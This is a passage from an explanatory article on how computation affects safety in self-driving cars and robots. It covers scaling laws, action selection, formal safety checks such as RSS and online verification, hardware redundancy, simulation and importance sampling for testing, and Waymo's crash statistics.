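Because b is negative, the first term shrinks by the same percentage each time C doubles, a relationship called a power law. The constant L∞ is the loss that remains however much computation the developer adds. It may reflect how unpredictable people are, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their limited data and simplified description of the scene also contribute.

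The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation. The study describes this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the data, which refers to the ratio of the exponents. With ten times the computation, the best model would be about 4.3 times as large and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. Given the margins of error on the exponents, their ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9.

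For the same training computation, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models, which makes them easier to run on board.

The researchers also varied the computation used after training. They used three models of different sizes to generate between 8 and 1,024 possible futures each, then grouped these into six predicted paths per road user. Generating more futures made the predictions more accurate, and a small model generating many could match a larger one generating few. But the improvement levelled off, and beyond a certain number of futures, the larger model was more accurate for the same amount of computation. That number was different for each model.

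The study measures this crossover in arithmetic operations, not milliseconds. A chip can generate many samples in parallel but must compute a network's layers one after another, so sampling a small model may still be faster past the crossover.

All of these sampling results concern prediction error. One of the main measures is the distance between the road user's actual path and the closest of the six predicted paths. A model can do well on this measure if one of its six paths is right, but the car has to act before it's known which one that is.

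A separate experiment concerned driving. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the models to control a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, among road users that partly followed recordings and partly reacted to the car. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible plans for the car, and the software chose the one with the lowest value of

average distance to the other plans − α × (progress − average progress).

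In this formula, α sets how strongly the software prefers plans that move the car further along its route. Failures fell as training computation increased, again roughly following a power law. But the study counted as failures both collisions and cases where the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so it does not show how many collisions the larger models prevented. The number of plans was always 128, so the improvement came from training, not extra sampling on board.

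The selection formula also favours typical plans. If 120 of the 128 plans continue straight and eight brake for a pedestrian, the car will probably continue, even if braking is correct. A consequence engine would simulate both actions and predict the collision, provided its simulator included the pedestrian.

### Selecting among robot actions

A vision-language-action model normally produces one action, or one short sequence of actions, from each set of camera images. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) generates several actions and chooses between them with a second neural network. It starts with five actions from OpenVLA, a public model, uses their spread to generate 16 similar candidates with little computation, and scores each candidate with the second network, which has 7 billion parameters.

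On four tasks with a physical arm, such as stacking cups and putting a hammer in a basket, this raised the success rate from 35% to 60%. The tasks included objects and instructions that were not in the training data, and each method was tested ten times on each task. On simulated tasks similar to the training data, the improvement was 9 percentage points. In one of these, OpenVLA on its own often hit a wall while moving an aubergine towards a basket.

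Generating and scoring 16 candidate actions took about 650 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, compared with about 130 milliseconds for a single action. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about a metre in 650 milliseconds and 0.2 metres in 130. The extra delay could therefore cancel out any safety benefit near people unless a separate, faster system can stop the arm. Kwok and colleagues accept that their method may not suit tasks that need frequent control updates.

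A smaller scoring network reduces the delay. The scoring network in *RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 0.2 billion parameters and also predicts in which direction to adjust each action to improve it. It processes the camera images once and reuses the result for every candidate. On an older data-centre chip, a cycle took 0.09 seconds with 10 candidates, 0.62 seconds with 100 and 5.7 seconds with 1,000. Without the reuse, 10 candidates took 0.41 seconds.

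Dai and colleagues report that a physical robot's average success rate rose from 72.9% to 88.6% over seven test conditions, with ten attempts in each. Most of the improvement came when objects were in unfamiliar positions. In simulation, they added the same scorer to three models and counted how many tasks out of five each completed in a row. The averages rose from 3.19 to 3.33, from 3.61 to 3.84 and from 4.01 to 4.12. These are the best results from several settings, so they may overstate what a developer would get by choosing a setting in advance.

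Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, choose among candidate actions without a scoring network. They run the model with its full input and again without the instruction, the robot's joint positions, or both, then choose the candidate for which the two sets of probabilities differ most. They reason that an action that depends strongly on the removed information is more likely to suit the task than one the model would have chosen without it.

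On simulated pick-and-place tasks with 30 training demonstrations each, this raised the success rate from 5.3% to 7.2%. Additional training to prepare the model for missing inputs raised the rate to 14.2%. Jang and colleagues describe this as a 168% relative improvement, but the robot still failed about six times out of seven. With 300 demonstrations, the method and the additional training together raised the rate only from 43.2% to 46.9%.

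None of these three methods directly estimates the risk of injury. The scoring networks in *RoboMonkey* and *RoVer* learned to give higher scores to actions closer to a human demonstrator's. By that measure, a 2-centimetre error in empty space is as bad as a 2-centimetre error next to someone's hand. The third method, which has no scoring network, measures how strongly an action depends on the instruction or the robot's position, but a robot can follow an instruction closely while moving towards a person it hasn't detected.

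### When more candidates make the choice worse

Choosing the highest score from many candidates also tends to select errors in the scorer. Suppose that one candidate in 100 is dangerous but the scorer mistakenly rates it above all the others. If a fraction f of candidates are like this, the chance that the robot chooses one of them from N independent candidates is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f = 1%, the chance is 1% for a single candidate, 7.7% for eight and 47% for 64. Extra computation makes this robot more dangerous, even if each candidate is no worse than before. Small random errors do less damage. If they follow a bell curve, more candidates still improve the average choice, although the chosen candidate is usually worse than its score.

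Kwok and colleagues measured this effect on 1,000 recorded situations, defining error as the distance between the chosen action and the human demonstrator's. With V-GPS, an older scorer, the choices got worse with more than eight candidates. With their own scorer, the choices kept improving up to 64 candidates, where the error was 21% lower than for OpenVLA's single action. The comparison comes from the newer scorer's developers and does not show what would happen with thousands of candidates.

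A perfect scorer would do much better. Kwok and colleagues reduced the error by 59% with 10,000 candidates when they always picked the one closest to the demonstrator's action, which is possible only when that action is already known. A developer who already generates many good candidates may therefore gain more from improving the scorer than from generating more candidates.

A simulator that scores a car's manoeuvres has the same weakness. Suppose a car runs 1,000 rollouts for each of 20 manoeuvres and chooses one that had no collisions. The 0.3% limit no longer applies, because with 20 manoeuvres there are 20 chances for a dangerous one to get through by luck. For M manoeuvres with N rollouts each, a 95% limit that allows for this is

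ln(M ÷ 0.05) ÷ N,

which comes to about 0.6% here. The car could also run 1,000 new rollouts of the chosen manoeuvre alone, and if none ends in a collision, the limit returns to 0.3%. New rollouts correct for luck but not for mistakes in the simulator, because a pedestrian who never turns back in the first 1,000 rollouts will not turn back in the next 1,000 either.

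## Checking actions on board and stopping safely

A safety check determines whether any permitted behaviour of other road users could cause a collision if the car follows its planned path. If so, the software rejects the plan and uses a fallback manoeuvre. The check takes full account of unlikely behaviour, such as a pedestrian suddenly turning back, which a planner that relies on the most likely predictions may give little weight. It requires no probabilities, and a simple check takes far less computation than thousands of rollouts. But someone has to define which behaviour is permitted. If the definition is too narrow, the check misses real dangers, and if it is too wide, the car can hardly move.

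### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. No car can avoid every collision, because a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't stop another car from swerving into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore aims for a car that never causes a collision and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

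One rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The car in front might brake hard, and the car behind needs time to respond, during which it might still be speeding up. The minimum safe gap is

d(min) = v(r)ρ + ½a(max)ρ² + (v(r) + a(max)ρ)²/2b(min) − v(f)²/2b(max).

Here v(r) is the speed of the rear car, v(f) the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a(max) while responding and then brakes by at least b(min). The front car brakes by at most b(max). The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

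Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a(max) is 2 m/s², b(min) is 5 m/s² and b(max) is 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 metres. Cutting the response time by 100 milliseconds reduces the gap by 4.3 metres. That is more than the 3 metres in the earlier stopping example, because the formula includes the car's acceleration during the response time.

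When the gap becomes too small, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake by at least b(min) until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than b(max). Each dangerous period begins when the gap is only just safe, so the required braking prevents a collision during that period, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the safety of the rules for movement along the road with a theorem prover, software for constructing and checking proofs. Its method also extends the proof to the program code.

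The check needs little computation because the car can treat each road user separately and obey the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. Ten nearby vehicles require ten calculations, whereas a simulator would have to consider combinations of their paths, which multiply as vehicles are added.

A higher b(max) makes the car more cautious. Raising it from 8 to 10 m/s² in the example increases the safe gap from 55 to 66 metres. If b(max) were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the gap would be 111 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, since they define what one driver may assume about another.

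### Checking every legal move

Online verification checks each planned path against the scene around the car while it drives. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules.

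The software starts with the reachable set of every other road user. Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second it could be anywhere from 16 to 24 metres further along the road, and after two seconds anywhere from 24 to 56 metres. Over a long enough time, the reachable sets of a few vehicles can cover the whole road.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, use traffic rules to limit this growth. They assume that other drivers do not reverse or enter lanes for oncoming traffic, and they drop such an assumption for any driver who breaks it. They also avoid checking the whole planned path against every legal move. Instead, they check a short first part of the path followed by a fallback manoeuvre. The combined path passes if

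O(car, t) ∩ O(others, t) = ∅ for every time t in the plan,

where O is the area that a road user could occupy at time t. The car's own area includes the distance by which it might stray from its plan.

For example, a van in the next lane could legally cut in within two seconds. The software might plan a fallback in which the car continues for one second and then brakes behind the van. If the van stays in its lane, the software usually finds a new fallback in the next cycle that starts later, and the car drives on without braking. If the van cuts in and the software finds no new fallback, the car carries out the old one, which already allowed for the van's move. The fallback must end in a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a permitted place. The car also stores its latest fallback in duplicate memory, so the plan is still available if the checking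 computer fails.

In recorded urban scenarios, the 2020 study's car followed only verified paths, even with a planner unaware of other road users. Pek and Althoff also ran 127 tests with a BMW on a track for *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. For some, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. In one test, it accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fallback stopped the car just short of the dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder.

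The car stayed safe in all 127 tests. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three tests described in detail, on a processor slowed to save energy and limit heat. But the moving vehicles and pedestrians existed only in the car's software, and the method assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. The tests therefore provide little evidence about collisions caused by perception errors.

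### Control barrier functions

A check that either accepts or replaces a whole plan can cause abrupt braking. A control barrier function instead limits each command, so the machine slows gradually as it approaches danger. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety, then requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

This lets h fall quickly while h is large, but not at all once h reaches zero. The constant γ sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge.

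Suppose a car is approaching a parked lorry and can brake at b = 5 m/s². A suitable h is the gap minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/2b.

The gap shrinks at the car's speed v, and the braking distance changes with its acceleration u. Substituting both into the condition gives

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s the braking distance is 40 metres. With γ = 0.5 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Gap to the lorry | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
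|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | 5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

If the planner requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the lorry is 120 metres away, the software does not change the command. At 60 metres, it replaces the same command with moderate braking.

The calculation takes almost no computing power, but its result depends on the assumed braking rate. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², its braking distance from 20 m/s is 67 metres, so a car 60 metres from the lorry can no longer stop before reaching it. The designer also has to allow for latency.

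More complicated machines can solve a small optimization problem in each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the one the planner requested. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) notes that this can run in real time if the designer can identify a suitable barrier function. The designer can use the braking distance for a car approaching a lorry, but finding a suitable function for a drone in gusty wind is much harder.

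### Moving the hard computation offline

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can calculate which states are safe without such a formula. It treats safety as a game between the machine's controls and the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind. It divides each state variable, such as position, speed or tilt angle, into grid points. For every combination, it calculates whether the controls can prevent a collision.

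With 100 grid points per variable, four variables give 10⁸ combinations and six give 10¹². Storing one four-byte number for each combination takes 0.4 gigabytes for four variables and 4 terabytes for six. Chen and colleagues write that this method can approach real-time speed only with one or two variables, but their drone model has ten.

The FaSTrack method does its heaviest computation offline. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and the 2021 paper extends it. The onboard planner plans for a simplified model of the drone that can change direction instantly, which a real drone can't do. Before the flight, the software calculates how far the real drone could get from the simplified one, whatever path the planner chooses and for any wind up to a set limit. It also stores the commands that keep the drone within this distance.

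During flight, the planner adds the distance as a safety margin around every obstacle it detects and plans a path through the remaining space. The drone can use an ordinary controller most of the time but switches to the stored commands when it gets too far from the planned position. The offline calculation doesn't need a map, because the margin depends on the drone and the wind, not on where the obstacles are.

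Chen and colleagues could split the ten variables in their model into three groups of at most four. The four-variable calculations took about 12 hours on a laptop, using grids of 6.3 million points. An equally fine grid covering all ten variables would have about 4 × 10¹⁷ points. In the simulated flight, planning took an average of 5 milliseconds and finding the control command took another 5.5. The margin was 0.9 metres, and the drone stayed within it even in the worst permitted wind. But the margin applies on both sides, so the planner could not use gaps narrower than 1.8 metres.

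Additional offline computation can make the machine less cautious. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues calculated a safety margin that starts small and grows during each plan. The calculation took about 30 hours and 17 gigabytes of memory. The flight took 13.4 seconds with this margin and 14.6 seconds with a fixed one. Neither simulation included moving obstacles, and a gust stronger than the assumed maximum could push a real drone outside its margin.

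A developer can also train a neural network to approximate the results instead of storing them in a grid, which makes problems with more variables practical. But the network may label some dangerous states as safe, so its output does not prove safety. If a developer simulates 3,000 random states that the network labels safe and none leads to a collision, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such states are unsafe. This limit assumes that the simulator is accurate, and it applies to states chosen at random, whereas a machine might spend much of its time in the few that the network gets wrong.

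### A simple backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a complicated controller with a simple one that engineers trust. The complicated controller, which might be a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions. A switch hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. If the simple controller can only brake at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks the gap every 100 milliseconds, it has to act when the gap reaches about 42 metres, because the car travels 2 metres between checks.

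The engineers then only have to prove that the switch and the simple controller are correct. Pek, Koschi and Althoff make a similar argument for their safety layer. Their prototype modules contain only a few thousand lines of code, so companies could use existing tools to prove that the code meets its specification. Developers could then change the planner without certifying it again.

The fallback has to be safe in the machine's current situation. A car on a motorway may have to reach the hard shoulder before it stops, and cars that stop in a city can block streets.

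Waymo's independent validation layer also sits between the planner and the vehicle's controls. The company says a system that turns camera images directly into steering commands may fail in ways that are hard to understand. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop" for paths that break a limit or risk a collision, but describes it as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The description leaves out which parts are fixed rules, which are learned, and how often the layer rejects a plan. A learned checker might recognise dangers that simple rules miss, but it is much harder to prove correct than a controller that only brakes.

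### Duplicate computers and cheaper protection

Radiation or a temperature change can flip a bit in a processor, which might turn a command to brake into a command to accelerate. *VAP*, a study led by researchers at the University of Rochester and Georgia Tech, compares ways of protecting a small, slow vehicle against such errors. The researchers injected bit errors into the Autoware driving system and measured how often the errors affected its final output.

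| Protection | Latency | Extra computing energy | Driving time per charge | Errors affecting the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | | 7.7 hours | 46.5% |
| Software that looks for unusual values | 245 ms | 33% | 7.2 hours | 24.2% |
| Running every calculation twice | 347 ms | 75% | 6.6 hours | 11.7% |
| Three computers that vote | 164 ms | 170% | 5.6 hours | 0% |
| Two computers that save and restore their state | 610 ms | 92% | 6.4 hours | 0% |
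| Different protection for each stage | 173 ms | 4% | 7.7 hours | 0% |

The method in the bottom row protects different stages of a driving system in different ways. Sensing, perception and localization take a lot of computation but tolerate many errors, because each new frame resembles the last and a single wrong value stands out. Software that looks for sudden changes is enough to protect them. Planning and control are much more sensitive to errors but need less computation, so the system can run them on duplicate hardware and repeat a step if the results differ. In one control program, about 80% of errors affected the output, but the program ran in less than 0.1 milliseconds.

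On a drone, by contrast, using three computers raised the energy needed for a flight by only 5%. Running every calculation twice raised it by 30%, because the extra delay forced the drone to fly more slowly and stay in the air longer. The method that protects each stage differently raised the energy needed by less than 1%.

These tests covered only random hardware errors, not software bugs or attacks. The method also relies on separate stages. In the University of Rochester's *How to design autonomous machines that are more reliable and less costly*, Yuhao Zhu, one of the researchers, warns that a single large neural network can improve average performance while making the worst failures worse. Engineers can't trace such a network's failures to a particular module.

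Protection against bit errors also does not keep a car under control if its whole computer stops working. In the earlier cost example, a second identical computer would add 4.1 cents a mile. If each complete failure without a backup caused $100,000 of harm on average, the second computer would pay for itself at any failure rate above one per 2.4 million miles. This assumes that the backup prevents all the harm, which requires that the two computers do not fail together.

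A second computer can also do useful work before a failure, as in Waymo's cars. If one computer fails, the car presumably has less computing power, so it may have to drive more cautiously or stop.

### The cost of needless braking

Critics of cautious checks object that a car that prepares for every legal move will keep braking for things that do not happen. Needless braking delays passengers and can cause rear-end collisions. If each needless intervention had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $30,000 crash, one intervention a mile would cost 3 cents a mile in expected harm. The car in the earlier example is already 80% safer than human drivers, with only 8.4 cents a mile of harm remaining, so the check would have to remove more than a third of that to break even.

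Pek and Althoff measured how often their check would intervene in real traffic. They recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich, then ran the check on the recordings as if the driver's commands came from a planner. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%) failed to verify the driver's command. They judged 47 of these failures justified and 54 unjustified.

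| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek and Althoff's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| The sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| The software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| The software failed to find an available fallback | 14 | Unjustified |
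| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, which works out to four or five checks a second, so the 54 unjustified failures amount to roughly 12 seconds of needless intervention. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Pek and Althoff conclude that the check does not make the car overly cautious, but passengers would probably also see no need for many of the 18 interventions caused by uncertain sensor data. Because the car in the recordings did not respond to the check, the study could not show how drivers behind it would have reacted.

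Starting the fallback as late as possible can reduce needless braking. This gives other road users time to show what they will do, and the car can return to its original plan as soon as that plan passes the safety check again. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports that people in a user study felt safer and more comfortable when an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, included the safety layer.

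*Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gruber and Althoff, describes software that starts with a rough calculation that overestimates where other road users could go, so the car quickly has a cautious answer. If time remains, the software refines the calculation and may find that a path it had rejected is safe. A faster computer could therefore reduce needless braking without adding risk under the same assumptions.

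The most common cause of unjustified failures in Munich was the lack of right-of-way rules, which computation would not have fixed. Adding those rules would let the car assume that an oncoming driver will not turn across its path. The car would brake less often but be less prepared for a driver who breaks the rules. Pek and colleagues drop an assumption once a driver has visibly violated it, but by then the car may have too little room to stop.

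A car can prepare for such a driver without stopping at every junction by slowing down while that driver could still turn. Slowing from 15 to 12 m/s reduces the braking distance from 22.5 to 14.4 metres, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s². Driving a 60-metre approach at a constant 12 m/s instead of 15 m/s adds only one second.

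## Simulation and road testing before deployment

After choosing a car's computer, planner and safety checks, a developer needs to know how often the finished car will crash. Driving the car and counting crashes works for minor ones, but deaths are so rare that estimating how often they happen takes hundreds of millions of miles.

### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the death rate after N miles without a death is 3/N. Setting this equal to the human rate gives

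3/N = 1.09/100,000,000,

so N is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Even then, the developer could claim only that the cars are no worse than the average driver. To claim 80% fewer deaths, the developer would need the cars to drive five times as far, or almost 1.4 billion miles, without a death. A single death would raise the upper limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and the developer would then need 435 million miles to support the original claim.

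Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit, because the developer has to wait for deaths to happen. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that this reasoning assumes the car and how people use it stay the same. If a developer replaces the main neural network after 200 million miles, those miles are only indirect evidence about the new network.

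Road tests can provide evidence about injuries much sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that an autonomous vehicle's rate is lower. A robot maker can also test many machines at once without putting anyone at risk. To show that an arm hits a dummy hand less than once in 10 million movements, the maker needs 30 million movements without a hit. If each movement takes ten seconds, one arm would need nine and a half years, but 100 arms would need five weeks.

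### Why plain simulation is slow

Simulated crashes hurt nobody, but in realistic traffic they are as rare as real ones. By the error formula for onboard rollouts, the standard error after N trials, as a fraction of a small probability p, is about

1/√(Np).

If an event has probability p in each trial, N trials produce Np events on average. Estimating p with a 10% error requires 100 events, or 100/p trials. For an event that happens once in 80 million miles, slightly more often than a death occurs on US roads, the developer has to simulate 8 billion miles.

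At 30 miles an hour, 8 billion miles is 267 million hours of driving. Ten thousand computers, each simulating one car in real time, would need three years, and nearly all the miles they simulated would be ones where nothing happens. The developer would have to repeat the simulation for each new version of the software.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then gives each one less weight to compensate. If a pedestrian steps out on one in 10,000 passes of a crossing, and the car hits one in 100 of those pedestrians, the collision probability is one in a million per pass. Without importance sampling, the simulation needs 100 million passes to estimate that probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

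The developer could instead make the pedestrian step out on half of the simulated passes. That is 5,000 times as often as in reality, so each of these runs gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, the pedestrian steps out about 10,000 times and the car hits about 100 of them. The estimated collision probability is

100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, with the same 10% error but 5,000 times fewer runs. In general, the weight of a run is P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the simulation.

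If pedestrians actually step out on one pass in 5,000, the weights are wrong and the true risk is double the estimate, however many runs the developer adds.

The method can also miss crashes that the developer did not make more common. Suppose that in one of every million passes, with no pedestrian involved, the car brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind. Only about 10,000 of the 20,000 runs have no pedestrian, so this crash has a 99% chance of never appearing. The developer would report a risk of one in a million, give or take 10%, when the true risk is two in a million.

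### Searching for failures

Adaptive search is another way to find crashes. Software runs a scenario, measures how badly it went for the tested car, and uses the result to choose a more dangerous one. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to do this by controlling the eight vehicles nearest the tested car. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes in either direction or choose one of 31 accelerations, which gives about 1.4 trillion combinations for the eight vehicles at each step. The network received a reward only when the tested car crashed. In one crash it found, a vehicle cut in ahead while two others closed in from behind on either side, leaving the car no way to avoid a collision.

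A developer can learn from such failures, but the number of failures a search finds is a poor guide to how often the car will crash. A search might find 500 versions of this three-vehicle trap and only one crash caused by a faded lane marking, even though the trap might occur once in ten billion miles and the lane-marking crash once in a million. Fixing the lane-marking problem would then prevent 10,000 times as many crashes as fixing the trap. To compare the two, the developer needs the probability of each scenario in real traffic, which a search for crashes alone does not provide. A search that finds no crashes is also weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed the dangerous scenarios.

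### Combining search with importance sampling

Feng and colleagues also trained a network to estimate crash rates. They built a simulation of normal traffic from recordings of human drivers. The surrounding vehicles behave normally most of the time, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The software records each increase in probability so it can weight each crash correctly.

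Such networks are hard to train because most driving contains no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the rest together. When used to search for failures, it removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

To estimate crash rates, the researchers changed the reward to penalize the network for each heavily weighted crash, because a few of these can make an estimate unreliable. The penalty encouraged the network to produce the crashes that are most likely in normal traffic.

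On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre runs with this more dangerous traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million runs in normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rates, types of crash and differences in speed at impact all agreed within the precision of the test. The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Runs in normal traffic | Runs with the trained network | Reduction |
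|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Physical car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Physical car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

In the last two tests, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove on a real track among virtual vehicles. The claimed speed-up of up to 100,000 times comes from these tests. Their normal-traffic figures were calculated, because running 25 million tests on a track would be infeasible. The savings also exclude the computation used to train the network.

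Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning they match, on average, the crash rate in the simulated normal traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than the simulated ones, the estimates will be too low. The study mainly varied the roads and the behaviour of other vehicles, not the weather. The vehicles around the Lincoln were virtual, so the track tests could not show whether its sensors would have detected real ones.

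### Learned world models

To test perception as well as driving decisions, a simulator has to produce the images and lidar readings that the car would receive. Some simulators reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions. But if the tested car takes a very different route from the recorded one, the simulator lacks data for parts of the scene and its images degrade. A learned world model instead generates images and readings in response to the car's actions, based on patterns in its training data.

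In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Engineers can change the simulated car's actions, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, and can change the weather or create a whole new scene by describing it in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data.

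This allows closed-loop tests of unusual events. For example, an engineer could take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had driven on. Longer simulations take more computation and their quality is harder to maintain, so Waymo also has a more efficient version of the model for them.

These are the company's own claims. The announcement describes the simulations as highly realistic but does not compare simulated crash rates with real ones. The study by Feng and colleagues, by contrast, was published in *Nature* and compared its weighted results with direct simulation of normal traffic, though not with real traffic.

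Waymo also mentions "tens of billions" of simulated miles but doesn't make clear whether this is a weekly figure or a total. Even 10 billion miles would exceed the 8 billion needed to estimate the rate of an event that occurs once in 80 million miles. But simulated miles can support such an estimate only if dangerous events occur at realistic rates or are weighted correctly. A developer who uses a world model to generate a scene with an elephant, for example, still has to find out how often cars encounter elephants on real roads.

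### The gap between simulator and road

As with onboard rollouts, extra runs do not correct the simulator's own errors. If B is the difference between the simulated and real collision probabilities, the typical error after N runs is

√(B² + p/N),

where p is the collision probability in the simulator. Suppose p is one in a million per run, but the real probability is two in a million because real pedestrians are less attentive than simulated ones. After a million runs, the typical error is about 1.4 in a million. After 100 million runs it is 1.005 in a million, and after 10 billion it is still just above 1. The last hundredfold increase in computation reduces the error by only half a per cent.

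The gap can be large even in a simple corridor with slow-moving robots. In the corridor experiment by Blum and colleagues, the physical robot spent almost six times as long close to others as it did in simulation.

Waymo replayed real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the dangerous situation, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Replaying real crashes is more informative than testing in invented scenarios, but the study could not compare its results with real outcomes because nobody can repeat a fatal crash with the automated car in it.

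Developers can check a simulator against events that are more common than fatal crashes. If a fleet brakes hard about once every 1,000 miles, a million miles provide about 1,000 examples, enough to measure the rate with a standard error of about 3%. A very different rate in simulation means the simulator is wrong about something. Even if the rates match, the simulator could still be wrong about fatal crashes, which may involve behaviour that rarely causes hard braking or hazards that nobody thought to simulate.

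### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data. Almost 90% of these miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. The next table compares the number of Waymo cars in crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

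| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's published figures, with the human rates taken as exact. The figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have changed the count considerably, so the interval is wide.

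Waymo's 271 million miles do not show that its cars are less deadly than human drivers, even though the total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its total also combines miles driven with many software versions and includes only surface streets, while the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is an average for all US roads.

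The results have changed little as the mileage has grown. An earlier Waymo study found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo, analysed the first 56.7 million miles. The reduction was 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

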